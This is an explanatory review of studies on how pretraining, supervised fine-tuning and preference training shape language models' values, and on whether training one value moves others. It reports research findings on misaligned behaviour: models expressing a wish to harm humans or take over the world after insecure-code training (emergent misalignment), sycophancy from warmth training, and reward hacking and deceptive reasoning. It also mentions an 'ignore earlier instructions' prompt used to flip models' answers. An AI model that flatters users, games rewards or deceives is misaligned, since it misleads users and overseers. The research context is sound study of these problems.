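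That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Both starting models had already been through their developers' tuning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The preference data also had a visible effect, as models trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers put more weight on feelings than those trained on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset with more varied instructions. In the PPO runs, the researchers used the same reward model for every dataset, which limited how much the choice of dataset could make the models differ.

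Because the weights add up to 1, this method can't detect when a model becomes both more honest and more considerate. It can show a change in the trade-off between them, which later training may also affect. Among commercial models, versions that reason before answering scored about 0.2 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for trying to appear informative than versions that don't. But most of these comparisons were between different releases, which probably differed in other ways too.

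### Changing the pretraining text

A more direct test would pretrain two otherwise identical models on different text, give both the same later training, and compare their values. Christian and colleagues cite several experiments that changed pretraining. Korbak and colleagues (2023) pretrained models in line with human preferences and found that this worked better than aligning them afterwards. In 2025, two teams led by Kyle O'Brien and Yanda Chen filtered the pretraining data and reduced the risk from adversarial attacks. Maini and colleagues (2025) report that safeguards during pretraining protect a model against malicious attacks better than safeguards added later.

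These results show that the effects of pretraining text can survive later training. But Christian's team mainly describes safety outcomes, and removing dangerous material is a different change from making the text kinder. To learn whether web text ties kindness to inclusiveness, researchers would need to alter how often the two occur together in the corpus while keeping the amount of each the same.

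### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models from the base version onwards. At many points in training, they sampled five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and religion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

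SFT changed the answers early and substantially. The team trained Llama and Qwen base models on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and most of that change came in the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, it was about as likely as before to give a neutral answer, but 15 points more likely to support immigration.

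Each model moved towards the typical stance of its training data. Of the WildChat conversations on these topics, 72% were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced discussion. Developers built these datasets mostly to teach models to follow instructions, so the models learned stances that the developers hadn't deliberately chosen.

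The researchers then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. With the UltraFeedback dataset, the average probabilities changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| | Neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| | Neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
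| Climate action | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| | Neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of ordinary preference training as minimal. That is fair for some of these figures but not all, since SimPO raised support for climate action by more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. They attribute the small changes to the narrow gap in values between preferred and rejected answers, which differ mainly in style.

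To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they used DPO to train the smaller Llama model to prefer the supportive answers, its support for immigration rose by 53 points, and when they reversed the labels, its opposition rose by 46. On abortion, the corresponding increases were 84 and 90 points. Preference training can therefore override the values from SFT if the two answers in each comparison differ enough in values.

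PPO changed the same model's support for immigration by no more than 2 points, and SimPO raised it by 15 when the data favoured support. Bhatia's team attributes these differences to the algorithms. PPO penalises distance from the SFT model, and SimPO stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers once it is large enough. But the team also trained DPO at 20 times the learning rate it used for PPO and SimPO, which could explain much of the contrast. PPO did have a large effect in another of the team's configurations, where it lowered support for climate action by 41 points when the preferred answers opposed it.

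The synthetic data covered all 11 topics at once, so the experiment didn't test whether a change on immigration alone would carry over to abortion or religion.

### Values in Olmo after each stage

The researchers who rebuilt the test of 265 values to exclude refusals also followed one model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, through its whole tuning process. They chose it because its training data and intermediate versions are public. After pretraining, its developers used two rounds of SFT, one on reasoning and one on following instructions, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning.

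The ranking of the 265 values changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, less during reasoning SFT and least during reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning had so little effect because it rewarded only answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. If so, this result is weak evidence about how RLHF affects values.

The base model gave low priority to safety-related values, mainly because it continued the text of harmful requests. Their priority rose during instruction SFT, which included examples designed to teach safety, and fell again during DPO. Refusals explain much but not all of this shared rise and fall.

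The researchers also tried to predict these changes from the training data. For DPO, they calculated how the model's internal activations differed between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. For SFT, they compared activations for the dataset's answer with those for the answer the model would have given. They then measured how closely the average difference matched the activations for each value, and predicted that the best-matching values would rise most. Predicted and actual changes usually correlated positively. Predictions from 1% of a dataset were about as good, which suggests that the relevant signals are spread across many examples rather than concentrated in a few unusual ones.

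DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons made Olmo less safe, even though the preferred answers are safer than the rejected ones. This is apparently because even the preferred answers were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. A prediction based on counting which values judges preferred would have got the direction wrong.

The effect of training also depended on what the model had already learned. The researchers trained Olmo on a subset of its own DPO data, then repeated the training on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The swapped training made the model safer and changed its values more. Strengthening values that SFT had taught seems to have been easier than reversing them.

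### One general factor or two dimensions?

The same researchers took activations for each of the 265 values from example answers that express it, then ran a principal component analysis on them. In the plane of the two largest components, one direction separated safe values from non-safe ones, and the perpendicular direction separated emotion from logic. Three datasets of bad advice, on finance, medicine and extreme sports, had almost the same direction in this plane, and training on them changed the value rankings in similar ways.

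One direction accounts for changes in dozens of values, which is evidence that many values share structure. But a general factor of goodness wouldn't put "trauma responsiveness" and "goal orientation" on opposite sides of the safety dimension, since most people would consider both good. A model can also move along the second dimension, becoming more emotional without becoming safer. Kindness probably belongs towards the emotional and safe ends, but growth orientation could be at either end of both dimensions, depending on whether an answer encourages a person or plans their progress.

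But the analysis can't rule out a general factor. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, so anything that all 265 values have in common would disappear. The value rankings can't rule one out either, because they show only relative priorities. The cases in this analysis are values, not models or answers, so two values may be close together just because similar answers express them. Claude wrote all the example answers, and another writer might have expressed the values differently.

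### Mixtures of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the training data more tightly. They paired groups of Americans who differed in party, education or religion, such as Democrats and Republicans, and used survey questions on which the two groups gave different majority answers. For each pair, they built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

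The team trained three base models along five paths, all starting with SFT. One path stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, with GRPO, or with both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture.

To score a model, the researchers counted the answers that matched each group's majority. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of matches, the model's agreement with the first group is

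$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

A model amplifies an imbalance in its training answers if its agreement with a group is further from 50% than that group's share of the answers. For example, if 70% of the training answers came from Democrats and the model's agreement with Democrats was 85%, the amplification would be 15 points.

Every training path amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of the training questions. The path mattered more than the choice of model or groups. Amplification was strongest after SFT alone or when DPO came last, and weakest when GRPO came last. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO provides little training signal once nearly all of a model's sampled answers agree, because their rewards are almost the same. Letting the model reason before answering also reduced amplification.

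The paths also differed in how well they removed an existing leaning. A second round of SFT on a mixture between 40% and 60% brought a Llama model back to equal agreement, however partisan the model was at the start. DPO on a balanced mixture left the model close to where it began, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to equal agreement. On some paths that included GRPO, no mixture restored equal agreement.

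Models that ended up with similar opinions differed in how easily a prompt could change their answers, depending on when in training they had acquired those opinions. When the researchers told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer, 14% of answers flipped among models that had leaned Democratic from the first stage, compared with 39% among models that had started neutral and become Democratic later. First-stage training can therefore have lasting effects that an ordinary test of the finished model would miss.

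A model's opinions can change without its traits changing, since it can adopt either Democrats' or Republicans' answers while remaining just as warm towards the user. The training sets also tied many opinions together, because each example gave one group's majority answer. Still, the models' answers shifted in the same direction, though by less, on questions that the training sets didn't cover. Training on some of a group's opinions therefore made the models adopt others. This fits both the idea that models generalise to a persona and the idea that these opinions were already correlated in web text.

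Political leanings could also pass from one model to another through unrelated data. Three smaller models, including two from other developers, all moved towards a partisan model's political side after training on its answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. Much SFT data comes from other models, so a model may acquire some of its values in SFT without seeing any text about those values.

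### Why the studies disagree about SFT and DPO

Bhatia's team found that ordinary preference training changed values much less than SFT did, while in Olmo, DPO was among the stages that changed them most. The two studies used different preference data, and the synthetic comparisons show that the choice of data can greatly affect the result. The studies also used different measures. A drop in refusals moves dozens of values in the 265-value test, but in a test of political stances it would mainly appear as fewer neutral answers. Neutral answers fell in all nine combinations of topic and method in the table above, so DPO may have had a similar effect in both studies that the 265-value test magnified.

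Any such comparison also favors SFT because SFT comes first. A base model doesn't answer questions consistently, so part of the change during SFT is the model learning to give answers that researchers can score. If DPO came first, it might appear to set the values instead.

The stage that changes a model's values most may not be the stage that makes finished models differ from one another. Suppose SFT raises kindness from 3 to 8 in every company's model, and preference training then moves it to 7 in some and 9 in others. Preference training causes all the differences between these models, even though SFT changed each one more. A correlation across models depends only on those differences. Similarly, Llama and Gemma can keep different priorities from pretraining even if later training changes both models by much more than the difference between them.

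These studies mostly report changes in averages. Several averages can rise without the values being correlated, or while their correlation across answers stays the same, as in the formula for how rewarding one trait moves another. Measuring a model before and after one stage gives only two points, so any two values that both change will have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. More checkpoints from the same run don't solve the problem, because values that each drift steadily will correlate whatever the reason. Olmo's safety-related values rose in SFT and fell in DPO, which is more distinctive than a steady drift, but separate examples in the training data could still have moved each value.

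## When one value is trained, which others follow?

Researchers can test whether changing one value affects others by training a model towards that value and comparing its other values with those of a copy without that training. They have done this with single values, such as empathy and warmth, and with larger groups of good or bad traits.

### Fifteen values, one at a time

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues trained models towards 15 values, including empathy, curiosity, fairness and open-mindedness. They started from the preference pairs described earlier in which only one of the two answers showed a given value. They swapped the labels if judges had chosen the other answer, so DPO always rewarded the answer that showed the value. For each value, they trained a separate version of each of eight open models: the base, SFT and fully tuned versions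 of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, and the base and fully tuned versions of Mistral Nemo.

Each version then responded to 6,360 writing requests about 212 political issues, such as an essay on regulating cryptocurrency, and another Mistral model listed the values in each response. The researchers also tried a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to express the value. Averaging their results over models gives the following shares of responses that showed the target value:

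| | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three base models | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| Five SFT or fully tuned models | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4.2% | 39.2% |

Training alone raised the share by 6.6 points in the base models but by only 1.4 points in the tuned models. If training barely changes the target value, we can't expect it to change other values much. Prompting accounted for most of the increase in the tuned models but had no effect on the base models, which don't reliably follow instructions. The share rose to 24.1% in base models that had both training and prompting, and DPO may have taught them to follow the prompt as well as to express the value.

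The researchers list the five values that appeared most often when they combined training with the prompt. Some of the lists are:

| Target value | Base models | SFT or fully tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | empathy, understanding, support, respect, inclusivity | empathy, understanding, inclusivity, respect, compassion |
| Curiosity | curiosity, empathy, understanding, education, learning | curiosity, understanding, empathy, inclusivity, innovation |
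| Open-mindedness | open-mindedness, empathy, understanding, respect, inclusivity | open-mindedness, empathy, inclusivity, understanding, respect |
| Violence | compliance, empathy, understanding, accuracy, persistence | respect, understanding, inclusivity, justice, empathy |

Models trained for empathy often express inclusivity too. Models trained for curiosity often express empathy, and those that started as base models often express learning as well. These findings probably come closest so far to covering kindness, inclusiveness and growth orientation.

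But the lists don't show that these other values increased. Respect, understanding, inclusivity and empathy are all in the tuned models' top five whether the target is violence or empathy. Violence is missing from the list for violence, which Arora and colleagues attribute to earlier safety training. That list may therefore be close to what these models express by default, although a prompt that asks for violence could also lead a model to stress respect.

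The topics also favour certain values, since essays about immigration or fascism naturally mention justice and inclusion. Justice had only 3,590 training pairs but appeared in about half of the responses from models trained for it, while curiosity had 15,758 pairs and appeared in 14%. A lower β lets training move a model further, but the share for justice stayed between 49% and 51% at the three highest settings, from 0.9 down to 0.1, and rose to 59% only at the lowest, 0.01. Much of the justice in these responses therefore probably came from the topics or the prompt.

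To measure transfer, we need to compare how often a model expresses each value before and after training. Suppose an untrained model expresses empathy in 40% of its responses and learning in 2%, and training for curiosity leaves empathy at 40% but raises learning to 8%. Empathy would still rank far above learning, even though only learning had increased. Empathy appears on 20 of the 28 lists for other target values, so its presence on the curiosity lists is weak evidence of transfer. Learning appears on only one, the list for curiosity in base models, so its presence there is stronger evidence. But learning is close in meaning to curiosity, so this may not be transfer between separate values.

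The lists can also make transfer look one-sided. Empathy ranks high after training for curiosity, but not the reverse. A real asymmetry would contradict the formula for how rewarding one trait moves another, which predicts equal effects in both directions. But the same pattern would appear if empathy were a much more common label than curiosity.

Another problem is that the same Mistral model chose the training pairs and scored the results. If it tends to write "empathy, understanding" whenever an answer sounds friendly, it will select friendly answers for training and then label the trained model's writing with both values. And if the more empathetic answer in a pair is often also the more inclusive one, inclusivity could rise because DPO rewards it directly.

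The researchers repeated the training on one model with ORPO, another preference-training method. For each target value, they correlated how often the ORPO and DPO versions expressed each of the values measured, and the correlations averaged 0.95. This is weaker support than it looks, because two copies of the same model would express many of the same values when writing about the same issues, even if neither method had any effect.

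### What changed from the original models

Two of the study's other tests do compare the trained models with the originals. In one, OpenAI's o4-mini looked for 14 human-like behaviours in conversations, including empathy (being attuned to the user's feelings or experiences) and validation (treating the user's feelings and opinions as legitimate). Both increased after training for each of the 15 target values. In the fully tuned Mistral model, training for open-mindedness produced the most empathetic and emotional language.

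This is better evidence than the lists because it measures a change and uses a different judge. But if empathy rises whichever value is the target, the cause may be something all the versions share. For example, answers in the underlying datasets might be more validating than the original models' answers. Training on randomly chosen pairs from the same datasets would show how much of the rise is unrelated to the target value. These models also had the system prompt, which could account for part of the increase.

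The other test used 500 harmful instructions, such as requests for help with cybercrime. Models trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than the originals, and models trained for deception or violence refused less often. Much of this fits a general factor of goodness. But most people would consider creativity a good trait, and training for it reduced refusals more than training for deception or violence did.

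The comparison is uneven, however, because there were 30,779 pairs for creativity, 1,780 for deception and 637 for violence. All the versions went through their data five times, so the creativity version had about 48 times as much training as the violence version. Training for violence might have reduced refusals more with as many pairs as creativity had. Still, if there were a general factor and refusing harmful requests were a sign of goodness, training for creativity should have increased refusals, and the larger dataset doesn't explain why they fell.

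### Rewarding many good traits together

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's own models for 15 "beneficial traits" at once, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. They had a language model write difficult conversations for each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and education, and criteria for a good answer. They then continued training a model with reinforcement learning, drawing 5% of the data from these conversations and 95% from OpenAI's standard mix. A baseline model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computation, but only on the standard data.

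The trained model averaged 0.607 on seven of the traits, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. It also beat the baseline on 44 of 53 alignment tests from outside the trait dataset, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. With a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

In one example, a student had lost the data from a laboratory experiment, with the report due in 45 minutes, and asked for something honest that wouldn't ruin their grade. The baseline model suggested adding typical values, labelled as illustrative. The trained model advised against inventing numbers and suggested handing in an incomplete report that explained the loss and offered to repeat the measurements.

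In another run, the researchers limited the special 5% to conversations about health. The model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. Its score for avoiding reward hacking in impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its score on a broader misalignment test improved by 3.7 points, which could be chance. When the researchers instead removed health and science from the special data, scores on health tests still improved.

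Training on good behaviour in one domain can therefore improve behaviour in others, and overlap in subject matter can't explain this. But the experiment can't show which trait affected which. The full dataset rewarded all 15 traits, so rewarding truthfulness could have directly reduced deceptive answers, without any transfer from fairness or caution. The health-only run narrowed the topic but still rewarded beneficial behaviour in general.

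The 15 traits also cover kindness only partly. "Situational attunement" means reading a user's state and giving help they can use at that moment, which takes some consideration but not necessarily warmth. None of the traits is about growth orientation, or encouraging people to learn or improve. To find out whether training kindness raises inclusiveness or growth orientation, OpenAI would need to reward kindness alone and measure the other two.

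The error bars in the study show variation between test samples, not between training runs. The 53 tests of a single model are not independent experiments, because an unusual training run could raise or lower many scores together. This is less of a worry because the run without health data and the health-only run also improved on the baseline.

### Training for warmth

Not every good trait improves along with kindness. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used SFT to train five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on real chatbot conversations in which the responses had been rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They defined warmth as how far a model's writing leads users to infer good intentions, and human raters confirmed that the trained models came across as warmer.

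The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably refer to particular models and conditions. The gap between warm and original models also depended on what users said:

| What the user adds to the question | Increase in errors from warmth training (percentage points) |
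|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| An incorrect belief | 11.0 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |

Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is a form of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). If there were a general factor of goodness, a warmer model should also be more truthful, so this result is evidence against such a factor.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the increase in errors. After training on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, three of the models had error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models. The warm models wrote shorter responses, but adjusting for length still left an average increase of 7.0 points. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did.

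Even so, the training examples may have included some of the sycophancy. The researchers made the responses warmer partly by adding "validating language", which could teach a model to validate users' beliefs as well as their feelings. The experiment shows that this style of warmth lowers accuracy, but a model trained on examples that both comfort the user and correct the mistake might behave differently.

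Arora and colleagues found that training for empathy and other values hardly affected scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They contrast this with the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, and suggest that ordinary preference data protect a model's abilities better than rewritten responses do. But the two studies disagree less than this implies, because Ibrahim and colleagues also found little change on MMLU, except for an 8.6-point drop in their smallest model. Their main losses were on questions that models answered in their own words, especially when a correct answer meant contradicting the user.

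### Emergent misalignment

Bad behaviour can spread in a similar way. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the model then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's team and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (*The Persona Selection Model*, 2026) both treat this as evidence that a model's behaviour depends on broad traits.

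Jagadeesh and colleagues produced the same effect by training a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Its health scores fell by 0.30 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, as expected, but it also lost 0.36 on a general misalignment test and 0.46 on a set of alignment questions, neither of which is about medicine. A model that had already gone through the beneficial-trait training lost only 0.08 and 0.07 on these two tests, though its health scores still fell by 0.21 to 0.31.

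The comparison model in this experiment received no reinforcement learning, standard or special. The researchers acknowledge that a long period of standard reinforcement learning might protect a model as well as the special kind.

Emergent misalignment shows that training can affect behaviours that seem to have little in common, but it doesn't show that all good traits decline together. Its tests cover harmful intentions, dishonesty and rule-breaking, so a model could fail them and still respond warmly and readily help people learn.

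The wording of training requests also affects how far bad behaviour spreads. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the model can learn from the same code without becoming broadly misaligned. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Its effect is hard to explain by the training answers alone, because they are essentially unchanged.

### The persona explanation

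Marks and colleagues explain such results by treating the assistant as a character. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, so they predict that training on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that request.

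We can express the idea with Bayes' rule. If c is a possible character, x the request and y the answer in the training data, then

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Training a model on an answer raises the probability of characters who were more likely than others to give it, and so makes their other traits more probable too. Suppose a malicious character has a prior probability of 1% and would write unrequested insecure code 50% of the time, while a competent, honest character would do so 1% of the time. After one example of unrequested insecure code, the probability of the malicious character rises to about 34%. If the user asks for insecure code and both characters would comply 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1%. Training isn't literally Bayesian updating, but the calculation shows why it matters whether the user requested the insecure code.

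The same reasoning shows that kindness needn't bring growth orientation with it. Suppose that the Assistant is equally likely to be any of three characters, with these chances of giving a kind answer or a growth-oriented one:

| Character | Kind answer | Growth-oriented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive coach | 80% | 90% |
| Comforting friend | 80% | 20% |
| Drill sergeant | 20% | 90% |

Before training, the chance of a growth-oriented answer is 67%. Training on a kind answer makes the coach and the friend more likely and the drill sergeant less likely, so the chance falls to 59%. But if we replace the drill sergeant with a cynic, whose answers are kind only 20% of the time and growth-oriented only 20% of the time, the same example raises the chance from 43% to 51%. Whether training one value raises or lowers another depends on which characters are likely under the model and which traits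 each one combines.

The persona explanation resembles the earlier formula, in which rewarding kindness moves other traits according to how they vary with kindness in the reference model's answers. But the formula describes variation among answers to one prompt. Because characters differ in how they would behave across many prompts, the persona explanation can predict that training on medical data will affect behaviour in coding tasks.

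Warmth training fits the explanation reasonably well. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. If warm characters in the training text do the same, a model that becomes more like them should become less blunt and sometimes less accurate. The explanation could also account for creativity's effect on refusals, if creative characters tend to care less about rules.

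But we can easily think of a suitable character once we know the result. If training for creativity had increased refusals, we might have said that creative people are thoughtful and sensitive. For a stronger test, researchers could ask a base model which traits kind characters usually have and write down predictions before training another copy for kindness. It would count against the explanation if the training didn't also increase the traits that the base model strongly associated with kindness.

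Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. A discussion of *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong raises the question of whether models will remain persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's experiment, the model's behaviour generalised widely after reinforcement learning, but a model could do so without relying on a character.

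### Shared wording, refusals and answer quality

Training for kindness could also affect other values for simpler reasons. The main explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What else kindness training should change | When the effect should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Traits that kind characters usually have, even on unrelated topics | When the request gives another reason for the kind answers |
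| Shared wording | Values that people express in similar words or style | When the test expresses those values in a different style |
| Refusals | Values that a model can express by refusing | When both models answer the request |
| General answer quality | Anything that better answers tend to have, including accuracy | When both models' answers are equally good overall |

Some evidence suggests that models rely on writing style more than on values. *Do LLMs learn our preferences or just our behaviors* describes an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues in which a user's choices always paired kindness with formal writing and fairness with casual writing. The researchers then reversed the pairing and checked which option the model would choose for that user. On average, nine models chose by value only 30% of the time and usually chose by style instead. The models chose correctly when told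 which option stood for which value, so they could recognise the values.

The models in this experiment learned from examples in a prompt, and training might work differently. Still, a model trained to write gentle, validating answers could score higher for inclusiveness just because inclusive writing often has the same tone. A judge could check this by scoring inclusiveness in blunt answers, such as the one to the choir organiser. Shared wording is a much less plausible explanation for OpenAI's health-only result, because conversations about symptoms share little vocabulary with cheating on a programming test.

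Refusals explain some of OpenAI's results. On a set of alignment tests, the model trained on all 15 traits refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, the refusal rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by 11 points on average.

Seven of those 20 tests measure the traits the researchers trained. The average gain was 20 points on these seven and 6 points on the other 13, where results varied a lot. Among the 13, the score for avoiding reward hacking improved by 22 points, but a test of scheming improved by only 0.2 points, and deception in the model's written reasoning became very slightly worse. Refusals may therefore account for much of the improvement on some tests but clearly not on others. Refusals also can't explain the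 warm models' errors, since those models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models.

A general improvement in answer quality is harder to rule out as an explanation. The trained model also scored 4.7 points higher than the baseline on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test. The researchers report these gains to show the training did no damage, but the gains could also mean the model got better at working out what a good answer requires.

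To test this, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. So better answers in general are probably not the whole explanation. But if the standard training already rewarded helpfulness heavily, rewarding it in another 5% of the data might have added little. The trait rewards also came with specific criteria for each conversation, which could have taught the model to check its answers more carefully regardless of the trait.

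Warmth training is stronger evidence that better answers don't explain every shift in values, because the models became warmer and less accurate at the same time. This is also a reason to measure accuracy in any experiment on kindness. If kindness and growth orientation both rose while accuracy fell, generally better answers could not be the cause, but the model might only be telling users that they were doing well.

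## Do values share directions inside the model?

Training experiments show that changing one value can change others, but they don't show why. The network may represent several values along similar directions in its internal activations, so that strengthening one also strengthens the others. Researchers can test this by finding a vector for each value, comparing the vectors, and adding them to the activations one at a time to see which values change.

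### Finding a steering vector

A language model processes text in layers, each of which reads a long list of numbers, adds to it and passes it on. To find a vector for kindness, researchers collect kind and unkind answers and record these numbers at one layer, averaged over the words of each answer. Write h(x) for the result for answer x. The steering vector is the difference between the averages of the two sets:

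$$v = \operatorname{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{kind}} h(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{unkind}} h(x)$$

If the list had only two entries and averaged (3, 1) for kind answers and (1, 2) for unkind ones, the vector v would be (2, −1). Researchers steer the model by adding αv to its activations while it writes. A larger α should make its answers kinder, and a negative α should make them less kind.

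Averaging over many answers cancels features that vary at random, such as the topic, but every consistent difference between the two sets remains. If the kind answers are also longer and more inclusive, the vector will contain length and inclusiveness as well. Collecting more examples of the same sort doesn't fix this.

### What an angle shows

The usual measure of the angle between two vectors is its cosine:

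$$\cos\theta = \frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1\rVert\,\lVert v_2\rVert}$$

The cosine of two vectors equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Among random vectors with d entries, cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The activations of Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, which gives 0.017, so a cosine of 0.2 would be far outside the range expected for random vectors. But a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and vectors for unrelated traits can have much higher cosines than random vectors do.

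A positive cosine doesn't guarantee that steering one trait will change the other. Suppose the kindness vector is (1, 0, 1) and the inclusiveness vector is (0, 1, 1), where the third entry represents a gentle tone. Their cosine is 0.5, but if later layers make an answer more inclusive only when the second entry rises, adding the kindness vector won't affect inclusiveness. Steering one trait can also change the other when their vectors are at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), if later layers use the first entry as a cue for both kind and inclusive wording.

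The cosine between two value vectors is also the same in either order, so it can't show whether steering towards one value affects the other more than the reverse. *Steering Geometry* (2026) therefore compares the angles between value vectors and separately tests whether steering towards one value affects a model's behaviour on others.

### Morality in judgements of grammar and price

A general factor of goodness might arise because the network represents every kind of "good" similarly. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this in *Value Entanglement* using moral, grammatical and economic good, which have little else in common.

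They began with 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, such as donating a kidney to save a stranger. For one test, they wrote four versions of each sentence, with no grammatical errors to several. For the other, they wrote four versions that mentioned an irrelevant object at different prices, such as a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on a nurse's wrist. This gave each test 68 sentences in which morality was almost unrelated to grammar or price. One group of people rated the grammar sentences for morality and another rated them for grammar, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.05. The correlation between morality and the objects' actual prices was also 0.05.

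Many models' morality and grammar ratings of the same sentences were more closely related. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.39 for Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop a grammar score of −3.77 out of 10, and gave one about spending retirement savings on clean water 9.29.

Comparing the ratings with human ratings and real prices shows where the distortion lies:

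| Model | Grammar ratings and human morality ratings | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Price ratings and human morality ratings | Price ratings and actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

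Morality distorted the models' judgements of grammar and price, but grammar and price hardly affected their judgements of morality. All five models' morality ratings correlated at 0.91 or more with people's morality ratings, and at most 0.06 with grammar or price. Closed models showed no link between morality and grammar, but some of the smaller ones, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, showed one between morality and price.

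The evidence on price is weaker, because Cho and colleagues compared the models with shop prices rather than people's estimates. People might also think a watch is worth less when it appears in a sentence about a crime.

Immoral sentences and ungrammatical ones are both fairly rare in ordinary text, so the models might have given low ratings to unusual sentences. To check, the researchers measured perplexity, or how improbable a text is according to the model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity correlated only weakly with morality ratings (−0.15), and morality and grammar ratings remained correlated after adjusting for it. The two ratings still correlated at 0.40 on a set of sentences with similar perplexity at every level of grammar.

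The researchers also computed a morality vector from 48 good and 48 bad actions, and similar vectors for grammar and price. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the morality and grammar vectors correlated at 0.75. As in the ratings, moral content affected a sentence's position along the grammar vector, but grammatical errors didn't affect its position along the morality vector. For morality and price, the correlation was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one, so whether two values seem to share a direction can depend on the layer.

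To test whether the morality vector affected the ratings, Cho and colleagues reversed each activation's component along it. If u is the morality vector scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - 2(h\cdot u)\,u$$

This made Qwen2.5 7B's morality ratings less accurate and its grammar ratings more accurate. At the best layer, the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Moral information had apparently interfered with its grammar and price judgements.

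The repair is still somewhat puzzling, because if moral content simply added to grammar ratings, reversing it should distort them by the same amount in the opposite direction. Moral information may also reach the ratings by other routes, and the reversed component may cancel it. Removing the component without reversing it didn't give reliable results.

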